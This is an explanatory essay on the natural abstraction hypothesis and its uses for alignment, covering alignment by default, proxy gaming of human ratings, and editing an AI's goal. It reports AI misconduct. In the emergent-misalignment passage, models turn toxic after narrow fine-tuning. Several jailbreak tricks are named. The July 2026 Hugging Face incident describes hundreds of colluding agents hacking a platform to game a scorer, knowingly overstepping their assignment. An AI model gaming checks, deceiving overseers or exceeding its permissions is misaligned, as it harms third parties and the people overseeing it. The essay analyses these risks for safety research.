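# How natural abstractions would help align AI

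## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. The problem might be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, the world has good short summaries, and most minds, human and artificial, end up using much the same ones. For example, a person, an alien and a neural network that had to find their way through a forest would all arrive at something like the concept of a tree. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has worked on the idea since about 2020. His programme to formalise it, test it and apply it to alignment is called the natural abstractions agenda.

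In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail but keeps what is needed for prediction. An engineer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer chip and track voltages at various points, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logic circuit, and still predict what the program will do. The example comes from *Natural Abstractions*, a long outside review of the agenda by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023). Most possible summaries are far less useful. A random tenth of the facts about the chip, for example, would let the engineer predict almost nothing.

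### A gas in a box

In *The Plan*, his yearly statement of research strategy, Wentworth (2025) uses molecules bouncing around in a box to explain why different minds would settle on the same summary. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so the uncertainty grows exponentially. Suppose each collision made the error ten times larger. An observer with instruments a million times more precise than yours could follow a molecule for only six more collisions, after which you would both know equally little about it.

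Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box survive all this. Once the other information is lost, an observer needs just those three numbers to make the best available forecast, which is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how velocities spread among molecules at a given temperature. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, can do no better, because it too starts with some uncertainty about any real gas, though an omniscient being could. The 2023 edition of *The Plan* quotes Nate Soares, who makes the same distinction between an omniscient being on the one hand and humans and superintelligences on the other.

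The argument is appealing because it relies on hardly any assumptions about minds. An alien with a radically different brain would need the same three numbers to predict the gas. Chan and colleagues apply the same idea to a mouse fleeing a cat. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, while the motion of each hair is lost in noise before it could make any difference. This is plausible, but a gas is about the easiest case, and nobody has shown that a few variables summarize a cat the way physics shows that temperature helps summarize a gas.

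### One name, two hypotheses

Chan and colleagues separate two ideas that are both called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that a system carries in many places. For example, you can find a spinning gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it by averaging the velocity of the atoms there and dividing by the distance to the axle. Every patch gives the same answer. The velocity of a single atom isn't redundant in this way, because you couldn't recover it from a patch on the far side of the gear.

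Either idea could be true without the other. Wentworth has theorems about information of this kind, but none implied universality when Chan and colleagues reviewed them. Most of the hopes for alignment depend on universality, which the reviewers break down into four claims.

The hypothesis's most basic claim is that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. One observer of a gear may track its rotation and another its temperature or mass, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of a given atom. Minds draw on a small pool of information and leave nearly everything else unused. In 2023, Wentworth tentatively took the claim to cover "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which include brains shaped by evolution and neural networks shaped by many small training adjustments.

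A shared pool would not guarantee shared concepts. If ω is the gear's rotation speed and T its temperature, a mind could in principle track the blend aω + bT for any numbers a and b, which gives a continuous family of slightly different concepts. So the hypothesis must also claim that the abstractions minds actually use are roughly discrete, with very little in between concepts like rotation speed and temperature. Some blur is acceptable, but how much matters a lot for alignment, because an AI whose concept of harm differed slightly from ours might agree with us in every case we thought to test. Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, has worried that there may be too many near-identical natural abstractions for the idea to be useful.

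The hypothesis also includes the claim that any general-purpose mind *can* learn all of the natural abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples. Without this claim, two minds could draw on the same discrete set and still overlap very little, so an AI's concepts might all be natural yet foreign to us. However, a larger mind may track things in more detail than a human brain can hold.

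Finally, the class of minds in question must include both humans and machine-learning models. As the reviewers point out, Wentworth wrote less about the models than about humans, but the hypothesis has no connection to AI unless it covers the models.

### How the evidence stands

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth supports the hypothesis by pointing out that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. An image of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and a rule for sorting apples from non-apples must classify each form as one or the other, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Each labelled example at best halves the number of candidates. Finding the right rule by elimination would take around 2ⁿ examples, and for an image n is in the millions. Babies must therefore start with a strong sense of what sort of thing a concept is.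 But babies all have human brains, so this is weak evidence about minds in general.

Neural networks make a better test. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is closely related to universality. Under this hypothesis, networks' internal representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one network learns from text and another from images. Their main experiment used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model gave each picture a position in an abstract space, and a language model did the same for each caption in its own space. For each captioned picture, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours in each space and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

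Follow-up tests in 2026 support a coarser convergence than the name "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can score as similar even when their representations are unrelated, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairs. After the correction, similarity of overall layout correlated much less with capability (0.45 instead of 0.86 on one standard measure), while neighbour overlap still correlated at about 0.85. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, report that models agree on which items belong together even beyond close neighbours, but agree much less on the distances between them. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool from 1,024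 items to 15 million, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas models of the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 or more. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the detail inside them differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict the tests are, since matching ten neighbours out of millions is a far finer test than matching ten out of a thousand. They add that the shuffling correction may itself have removed the trend in overall layout, which they regard as an open question. In a first result from brain data, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, compared 14 models of human brain recordings and found that the better ones resembled each other more, but matched vision and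 language models only in part.

Even perfect convergence between networks might not show that their shared abstractions come from the world itself, because these networks mostly learn from photographs people took and sentences people wrote. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories, rather than on reality as such. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly that similar learners under similar pressures will form similar abstractions, much as sharks and dolphins have the same shape, even if the world doesn't determine the result. Its example is an image classifier that recognises apples as reliably as people do until someone adds a little carefully chosen noise, after which it labels them toasters. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions are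 much more resistant to such noise, and the changes that still cause errors look meaningful to people too. So the match with human concepts depended in part on how the network was built.

If an AI shares our concepts only because it was trained on our data, we still get most of what we want for alignment. But the gas argument would then give no assurance that the match would hold under a new design or heavy optimisation.

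### From shared concepts to an aligned AI

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely true, an AI could share our concepts without sharing our goals. Two chess players can share every concept in the game, from material advantage to king safety, and still want opposite results. Shared concepts can even make an AI with different goals more dangerous. A chess player who understands what you are trying to protect is a more dangerous opponent, and an AI that has learned what its overseers dislike knows what to hide from them.

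The natural abstraction hypothesis can help align an AI only if it is also true that the AI has the concept we care about, that we can find that concept inside the AI, and that the AI acts on it.

A mind that could learn a concept may never have had occasion to, as with snow. Some things people would like an AI to understand may also not be natural abstractions. Wentworth remarked in the AXRP interview that people care about trees and windows, not fluctuations of quantum fields, which makes it likely that the *objects* of human values are natural abstractions. It is much less certain that the values themselves are.

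Finding the concept is a task for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute. A trained network is an enormous collection of unlabeled numbers. Researchers often pick a unit in advance, such as the single neuron, and then discover that it responds to several unrelated things. *The Plan* of 2023 takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong unit. Wentworth does not claim to know the right one. In the 2025 edition, he concedes that his mathematics covers which information has to travel between the parts of a system, but covers much less of how to represent that information.

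An AI that has learned a concept may still not act on it. Alignment researchers divide this problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a goal that is good to pursue. *Inner alignment* means getting the trained system to pursue the goal its designers chose. For example, a company might train an assistant to score well with human raters, using the ratings as a measurable proxy for what it wants. If the raters reliably prefer flattery to truth, an assistant that faithfully pursues high ratings is a failure of outer alignment. If the ratings are flawless but training produces an assistant that pursues something else that happened to earn the same scores, inner alignment has failed. Natural abstractions could help with either problem, but it isn't enough for the AI to have the right concept. Designers might state the goal using a concept the AI already has, or look inside the AI to check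 which concept is steering it.

### Why Wentworth calls abstraction a bottleneck

Although the hypothesis leaves so much open, Wentworth has spent years on abstraction instead of working on goals directly. He treats any single alignment plan as one possible path among many, so he looks for subproblems that would block very different plans. Understanding abstraction is his leading candidate, and *The Plan* of 2023 describes three routes to it.

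One route is interpretability, which aims to translate reliably between a network's concepts and ours and so needs a precise description of both. Another is the theory of agents. Suppose we want a test that picks out, from a raw physics simulation, anything that makes copies of itself, as a bacterium does. No copy is perfect down to the atom, so the main difficulty is defining what counts as a copy. Goals raise a similar difficulty. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is, yet "the tree" is a high-level concept in that person's head, and there is no general method for matching such concepts to things in the world. The last route is philosophy. Some researchers think alignment is stuck because we can't work out what we want, and Wentworth estimates that 60 to 80 percent of philosophy consists of finding precise versions of intuitive concepts.

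These examples show that questions about abstraction turn up all over alignment. It is less clear that anyone has to answer them in general before making progress on the particular problems. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objected that we can study agents without first settling the philosophy of words. Wentworth partly agreed. He said that physicists worked out force and mass without a theory of concepts, and that people might work out agency the same way. But they did not seem to be getting there very quickly, and he expected that studying abstraction first would be faster. This is a claim about the speed of research, and it is weaker than "bottleneck" suggests.

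## Alignment by default: ordinary training finds human values

If the methods companies already use were enough to align AI, nobody would need a theory of abstraction to do it. Companies usually build a chatbot by training a network to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjusting it with feedback that rewards the answers human raters prefer. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that this kind of training could produce an AI that pursues human values, without anyone having worked out how. He gave it about a 10 percent chance, which he thought might still beat many of the more elaborate proposals of the time.

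### Where the values would be

A perfect simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would predict everything the trees do, but nothing in it would be labeled "tree", and you would still have to work out which molecules belong to which tree. In the same way, a molecular simulation of a town must contain the townspeople's values somewhere, because those values affect what people do. Wentworth concludes that a good enough predictive model gets human values without extra effort, and that the hard part is pointing to them, which means picking them out of the model so that an AI can aim at them.

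Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarize, which helps alignment. Networks trained only for prediction often represent trees with a single neuron, or with one direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth calls this a simple embedding. It happens across many network designs and datasets, and he thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction.

Human values look like a worse candidate. Evolution left people with a jumble of drives that happened to help their ancestors reproduce, and it isn't obvious why another mind would find it convenient to treat them as a unit. Wentworth answers that a tree is also a jumble left by evolution, yet "tree" is still a good summary. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since values are a property of humans and not objects in their own right. He likens them to a tree's branching pattern, which is one part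 of what people know about trees. On this basis, he gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. That estimate depends heavily on the branching analogy, and his largest single source of doubt was how to think about such properties.

### Why noisy feedback might help

The second stage of training strengthens whatever in the network earns good ratings. If the network already has a simple representation of what people value, using it is an easy way to score well. The AI would then be using, in Wentworth's words, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy", where "our proxy" is the ratings.

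Ordinary training can find human values only if the ratings are good enough to indicate those values but too noisy to reveal how the raters produced them. Suppose raters skim long answers and prefer answers that agree with them. If training can pick up on those habits, a model of the raters will score higher than a model of human values, so training will favour the model of the raters.

A toy calculation shows how the noise protects us. Suppose raters mark answers out of ten, their marks for equally good answers scatter by σ = 2 points, and they consistently give flattering answers b = 0.1 points too many. The average of n ratings is off by about σ/√n, so the flattery bonus starts to stand out at around n = (σ/b)² = 400 ratings. With far fewer ratings, "what people value" explains the marks as well as anything else does, but "what raters like" explains them better once there are far more.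 So the window narrows as companies collect more feedback and models get better at spotting patterns, both of which companies want. Wentworth himself warned that there might be no window at all.

He expected most training objectives to miss human values. But developers experiment and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, so they might stumble into an objective that works. He expected this to fail mainly through deception, though not necessarily by an AI that plots against its developers. A process that keeps whatever looks right to developers will produce systems that look right, whether or not they are. This is the problem of proxies again, with the developers' impressions in place of the ratings.

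Wentworth gave this second step a 10 to 20 percent chance of succeeding if the first one does. Multiplying by the first step's 70 percent chance gives 7 to 14 percent, which he rounds to about 10. Both inputs are rough personal judgments, so the result is rough too.

For the long run he halved the figure, to perhaps 5 percent. People will build more powerful systems, and training that happened to work once may not work on those. The first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, although nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself. He did see a big advantage in an AI that had learned human values themselves, because it would have a basically correct target to pass on. An AI that had learned only an approximation might pass on its errors, which could grow with each generation.

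### Raters make predictable mistakes

Noise hides the raters' habits only if their errors are mostly random. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If raters reliably trust a confident tone, then the concept that best predicts their ratings is what raters approve of, mistakes included. A powerful AI that pursued this concept would look for situations where people approve of things they would hate if they understood them.

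Wentworth accepts the objection. He quoted it at length in *The Plan − 2023 Version* but still gave alignment by default a roughly 10 percent chance of working. He expected the natural abstraction part of the story to hold up, but not the part about rewarding the network and fixing problems as they appear. Developers who miss a flaw the first ten times will probably miss it the next ten times, and human feedback rewards a system for hiding its flaws.

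A reader of the 2020 post objected that an AI good at prediction will have concepts of what various groups of people *say* about values, as well as a concept of human values. When the feedback consists of what people say, one of those other concepts is likely to fit it better. Wentworth replied that this was basically where his estimate of 10 to 20 percent came from, so the objection is not a reason to lower the estimate further.

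The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't help us choose between "what raters approve of" and "what is good for people". The first concept may be just as natural as the second, and a network trained on internet text could learn it from the large amount of material about how AI companies collect ratings.

In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), former alignment researcher Simon Skade imagines a chatbot with a separate component, the critic, which reads the system's internal thoughts and learns to predict reward from them. The critic could come to favour honesty by comparing the chatbot's text with what the chatbot believes. It could also compare the text with what the chatbot thinks the *user* believes. Neither comparison is much simpler than the other, and a system that predicts how users will reply probably makes both already. The two give different results when the user is mistaken,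 and the second then predicts reward better, so training weakens the honest version a little every time a user rewards a comfortable falsehood.

Skade's critic starts from nothing, but he notes that today's language models start by imitating human reasoning, which he thinks probably does a lot to make them mostly nice. He is less sure that this will last as companies do more training by reward. He mentions as one possible remedy that developers could try to keep the AI from learning about its reward and the people who give it. Alternatively, they could deliberately try to stay inside Wentworth's window by instilling good values early and stopping the critic's training before it learns to value reward directly.

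### Whether human values are natural

Wentworth's 2020 post did not clearly distinguish human values from the things humans value. He later put the probability that the things humans value are natural abstractions at 85 percent or more, but he was less confident about the values themselves. Two people can share the concept of liberty but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. He doubts that values are natural abstractions mainly because cultures differ in this way.

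He also said that the original 70 percent had been about the things people value. But if an AI has clear concepts of liberty and safety and no simple concept of how people want to balance them, it lacks the ready-made target that the second step requires. So 85 percent can't simply replace 70 percent in the calculation, and the right number for human values themselves is presumably lower than either.

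A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* went further and argued that some concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may be much less natural for an AI than for humans. Skade similarly argues that a mind with no circuitry for love or laughter would find those concepts harder to learn, and that even kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem to us. The gas-in-a-box argument doesn't help here, because what makes a joke funny depends a lot on who is listening.

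But humans are part of the world that an AI has to predict. Wentworth agrees that an unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because it helps to predict what they do. An AI needs some concept of love to predict how a novel will end or explain why someone moved to another country, whether or not it can feel love. Skade grants that an AI trained to predict humans may well understand human concepts but do most of its own thinking in other concepts.

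The objection therefore gives little reason to think that an AI will lack the concept of love, but more reason to think that the concept will be complicated. A complicated concept is at a disadvantage in the second stage of training, where it competes with simpler ones that predict the ratings just as well. The commenter adds that how our values would change as we learned and reflected more also depends on how our minds work. An AI could match our present values well and still develop them in a direction we wouldn't.

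### Which concept does training pick?

None of this shows which concept a network ends up using in real training when several fit the feedback. Researchers have had some evidence on this since 2025.

The most encouraging evidence for Wentworth's mechanism comes from an alarming result called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues took several well-behaved language models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational.

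The educational version is the important control because it also contains insecure code. The models seem to have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's character. A natural reading is that they already had a broad concept of a malicious assistant, and shifting towards it was easier than learning a special rule about code. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models show some awareness of their own behaviour, and that this awareness shifts when more training realigns them. This is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it.

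So training on a narrow signal can make a network act on a broad concept it already has, which is what Wentworth's second step requires. But we can't tell from the experiments whether training for good ratings would make it act on human values or on the raters' approval. Raters would dislike both the insecure code and the toxic answers, so a model could reach the same bad behaviour by acting against human values or by seeking the raters' disapproval.

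*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It argues from familiar cases, rather than an experiment, that if training finds human values anywhere, it should find the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The rule is simple, it appears throughout the training data, and companies have spent years reinforcing it. No rater ever marked instructions for a nerve agent as a good answer, so the feedback was correct. Yet people have got past the refusals by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in a data file. The models apparently recognise the request as harmful even while they comply.

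Several commenters thought this conclusion was too strong. One said that jailbreaks are evidence of imperfect alignment, not of no alignment. Another pointed out that some jailbreaks work by getting the model to play a different character, so the usual assistant character may still be well-meaning. Other jailbreaks deceive the model. In a well-known one, the user asks for a napalm recipe that a late grandmother supposedly used to sing as a lullaby. Falling for this shows that a model is gullible, not that it has bad values. Jeremy Andreoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. On his account, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train a good character and can also easily make it dominant, and jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction.

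He seems to be right about that. But jailbreaks are also poor evidence for the rival theory that models pursue raters' approval, because raters would disapprove just as strongly of a nerve-agent recipe in Zulu. A model that consistently pursued either human values or raters' approval would refuse to write one. The failures look more like the result of what Skade calls a kludge, a messy collection of patterns that happened to predict reward during training and don't form any concept we would recognise.

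The most direct evidence on the raters' side of the question comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drawing on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

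Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched this check on. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began quickly joined in.

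This is close to the failure that Wentworth worried about in 2020. The agents had the relevant moral concepts, but they put their effort into modelling the scorer, and they usually favoured it over what they knew people would want when the two conflicted. Still, an automated scorer on a hacking test is very different from human ratings of everyday answers, and OpenAI had given the agents the job of passing the test. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The agents were not simply seeking high scores for themselves either, since some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn about the scorer.

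## Retarget the Search: editing the AI's goal directly

If we can't trust training to select the right concept, we might install it by hand. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed finding the part of an AI that makes plans and changing what it plans for. He called this "Just Retarget the Search", and it is still the last step of his strategy in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*.

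### How the edit would work

The proposal assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so the AI would have recognisable internal concepts of the things we might want it to aim at. It also assumes that training produces a *retargetable search*, meaning a process inside the AI that takes in a goal, returns a plan, and works for a wide range of goals. A car's navigation system is retargetable in this sense because the same program finds a new route when you type in a new address.

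Given both assumptions and excellent interpretability tools, engineers would take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the alignment target, such as human values, the user's intention or corrigibility (accepting correction).
2. Find the search process.
3. Overwrite the goal of the search with that concept.

Wentworth expects the details to be messier. Engineers would probably have to write a description of the target in the AI's internal language rather than just select an existing concept. They would also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was still forming, because otherwise the AI might be misaligned before they changed its goal.

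If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because engineers would set the goal themselves instead of rewarding good behaviour and hoping that the right goal developed. Wentworth complains that other proposals are a "shell game" that moves the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, and he regards his own as a true reduction of the problem. That seems fair if the assumptions hold, though much of the difficulty now lies in developing interpretability tools that nobody has.

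### What the edit leaves unsolved

Someone still has to choose the target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values", which may not be a natural abstraction. He doesn't give a reason, but an assistant has to work out what its user is asking for in nearly every task, so it has many chances to learn that concept. The drawback of targeting user intention is that some users have terrible intentions.

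The target also has to keep its meaning as the AI learns. Before ventilators, doctors had little need to distinguish a beating heart from a working brain when they called a patient alive. Once machines could keep the heart going, doctors had to decide which one they meant. An AI aimed at one of its early concepts could face many choices like this, and the edit doesn't determine how it would make them. Wentworth wants the AI to be competent enough to handle such shifts well, but he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He would prefer a target that leaves the AI open to correction even if the aim is a little off.

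Either assumption could also be false, though Wentworth sees some consolation in each case. If AIs have no natural abstractions, interpretability may fail altogether, along with many rival proposals. If they have no retargetable search, they may not be very dangerous. The second consolation is doubtful, because chess engines beat every human without being able to plan for anything outside chess, and an AI with similarly specialised skill at hacking or persuasion could do great harm.

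### Why a search might accept any goal

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that people usually plan by narrowing their options one constraint at a time. Someone who needs groceries in a busy week first looks for a free hour, then chooses a shop near wherever they will be, and only then remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home. Wentworth was replying to the many readers of the proposal who took "search" to mean generating complete plans at random and keeping the best, which people rarely do.

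Computers can do something similar in a maze. Suppose you start at (0,0) and the exit is at (3,4). If you ignore the walls, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Walls can only make the route longer, so the real distance is at least 5. A standard algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") makes this estimate for every square it reaches, adds the distance already travelled, and explores the square with the lowest total first. A square at (3,0), three steps from the start, is 4 from the exit in a straight line, so its total is 7.

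If the exit moves to (6,8), the straight-line distance from the start becomes 10, and the total for the square at (3,0) rises to about 11.5. The algorithm will explore different squares, but nobody has to rewrite it. The straight-line rule is a *heuristic*, a shortcut for deciding where to search first, and it works for any exit.

The rule comes from problem relaxation, a general method that drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer to guide the search on the full problem. Dropping the walls gives the straight-line rule, and dropping every constraint except the calendar gives "find a free hour first". Wentworth adds that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with very little free time should start with the calendar whether planning a holiday or a dentist's appointment. He partly attributes this to natural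 abstraction, since controlling the few variables that matter at a distance is useful for many goals.

This shows that a general search can be efficient, but not that training will produce one. Wentworth argues that it will because a general search is compact, and training favours solutions that need fewer of the network's parameters. The other parameters can then vary without changing the network's behaviour, so more settings produce that solution. For example, a good way to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is to find routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. One search that accepts any destination can solve all of these smaller problems, and it needs fewer parameters than a separate procedure for each.

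Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, found the argument from smaller problems persuasive only for networks that can feed their results back into themselves. The transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information through a fixed series of layers, though today's models get a loop of sorts by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. He also doubted that training favours compactness so strongly. If it did, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even a factor of two would leave half of the network's dimensions free, already a lot. Vendrov still came away thinking it more likely than before that something like A* would emerge.

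### Where the planning skill is

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called the proposal an interesting baseline but preferred the more complicated schemes it was supposed to replace. One of these is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Even crude interpretability tools might let one debater show that the other was thinking about making a pathogen. Retargeting does not benefit from such crude tools, because engineers have to find the whole goal and replace it.

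His main objection was that a network probably won't contain a retargetable search. An AI that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those candidates. If that skill is specific to the old goal, changing how the AI chooses between the candidates won't help much. For example, an AI that has only ever thought of ways to raise profits may have no good plans for improving people's health.

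Wentworth answered by pointing to the maze and to problem relaxation, which can produce heuristics for a new goal. Shah then asked what role the search would play in the AI. If the whole AI were one search with a permanent goal, training would strongly favor filling it with shortcuts for that goal. If the search were only a tool used by the rest of the AI, the part that decides what to search for would be the part that needed aligning.

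Wentworth had the second arrangement in mind. He proposed changing only the "outermost call", the search that starts the others. Suppose an AI's overall goal is to run a hospital, which leads it to search for a bandage supplier and then for a delivery route. Engineers would change the goal of running the hospital and leave the rest alone, because the AI still has to be able to look for bandages. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor role. He was also unsure where the AI's concepts would be in such a system.

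People give a chatbot a new goal whenever they type a request, so something in these models accepts a very wide range of goals. This makes a general planning ability more plausible than it was in 2022. But the request isn't necessarily the model's top-level goal. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face directed much of their planning at the scorer rather than at their tasks.

Another commenter used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to argue for specialisation. Its search through possible moves could serve any goal, but most of its strength comes from heuristics that estimate how likely a position is to lead to a win. If you wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, those estimates would be misleading. Its endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, would be useless until someone recomputed them from scratch.

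The commenter expected the loss to be enormous, because good heuristics multiply the speed of a search. Sorting ten cards by shuffling until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while a standard sorting method needs about 25 comparisons. An AI might have a good concept of human values and still be poor at predicting how its actions would affect them over the long run. It would then lose out to AIs that kept the goals they were trained on.

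Wentworth replied that AIs as specialised as this won't be the general ones that pose most of the danger. Another participant thought it wouldn't matter if a retargeted AI was inefficient, because anyone with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget all of the AIs that mattered. That is optimistic when companies and countries are competing. The chess example also seems weaker than it first appears, since Stockfish only ever had one goal to learn. An AI trained on thousands of different jobs is more likely to learn skills that carry over. But it may never have practised pursuing human values over decades, and neither side of the exchange had evidence about how well general skills would carry over to that.

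Finding the search could be valuable even if retargeting fails. One commenter suggested that if engineers could at least read the AI's goal, they could restart training whenever they saw the wrong one forming. This would be slow and expensive, but they would discover the wrong goal before releasing the AI.

### Byrnes's version and its open problems

Steve Byrnes, who studies how to align AI built on the same principles as the human brain, has a similar proposal. Programmers would build a search into the AI, so the plan wouldn't depend on training happening to produce one. The AI would have a model of the world and a separate system that scored thoughts as attractive or unattractive. Engineers would find the concepts they cared about in the model and set those concepts' scores by hand.

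In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes listed what he would still have to solve:

- **The scores.** Someone has to decide exactly which concepts should be attractive, and how attractive.
- **Edge cases.** Concepts break down in unfamiliar situations. The AI will meet these as it learns, and it may also create them by thinking of plans that nobody has tried.
- **Infancy.** A young AI won't yet have learned the concepts we want it to pursue, so it has to be kept from doing harm until it does. A good sandbox, or isolated test environment, might be enough.
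- **Reading intentions.** Researchers can find a network's concept of a dog by showing it dogs and seeing which parts respond. There is no such picture of the AI's own intentions.

He later wrote up the approach as *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, and called it the "least-bad plan" he knew. He introduces it by asking how you might get someone to love the moon, starting from the person they most admire. He also discusses the worry that the AI would trick itself into thinking its goal was already met, but he thinks it wouldn't. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved it wouldn't tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and persuade themselves it was the moon, because they would judge that plan by how much they cared about the real moon.

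A reader objected that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger, and groups that value harmony often just avoid arguments. Byrnes also said engineers might pick the wrong concept to begin with. The activity they took for "human flourishing" might represent a person *saying* "human flourishing". This is the rater problem from ordinary training, except that the engineers would make the mistake themselves. They could run tests to tell the two concepts apart, for example by showing the AI people who flourish without ever talking about it.

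### Fifty years on an island

A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* questioned whether minds have a single goal that anyone could replace. The commenter argued that values are spread messily across a mind, in habits, drives, principles and ways of settling conflicts between them. Replacing those values with a precise new set might then be about as hard as writing a new mind.

Another participant replied that people can plan for goals they don't hold. If you ask yourself how you would rob a bank, your plan will be nearly as good as the ones you make for your own goals. So your ability to plan, at least over short periods, is largely independent of what you want. If an edit could start this kind of hypothetical reasoning and keep it going indefinitely, it would redirect a great deal of skill. The participant offered this as an intuition, not a design for the edit, but noted that current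 methods for aligning AI seem to work a little like this.

The first commenter agreed about short periods, saying that after perhaps a century or more of research in philosophy and neuroscience, someone might be able to make a person work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes. For longer periods, the commenter imagined a clever person living alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food and complete freedom, and asked whether one small edit at the start could keep them working on a particular hard problem in number theory for a significant part of that time.

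The trouble starts when the person asks, "Wait, why am I working on this?" An edit that stopped them asking would probably ruin them as a mathematician, because solving a hard problem means constantly asking which questions are worth pursuing, trying simpler cases and dropping approaches that lead nowhere. It is hard to see how an edit could block this one question without damaging that ability.

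An edit could instead supply an answer. False memories might convince the islander that hidden observers will reward them for a solution. But anyone who could make this believable could probably set up a real reward, which would make the edit unnecessary. Or the edit could make the person fascinated by the problem, as Andrew Wiles was by Fermat's Last Theorem. This might work on someone already close to being interested. It is much harder with an obscure problem, because the interest has to grow out of related ideas the person hasn't learned yet.

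After thinking about it for a few hours, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic, at least about well-defined research problems and if we could accept about a tenth of the person's full effort. The commenter thought repeated edits were more promising than a single edit, and that human values would be a harder target than number theory because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI developed afterward.

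Some AIs might never face a test as demanding as the island. If a system starts each job afresh and finishes within a day, an edit only has to last a day, and its developers can repeat it daily. But repeated editing helps least with the AIs Wentworth worries about most, which might run for a long time, change as they learn, and try to prevent the next edit.

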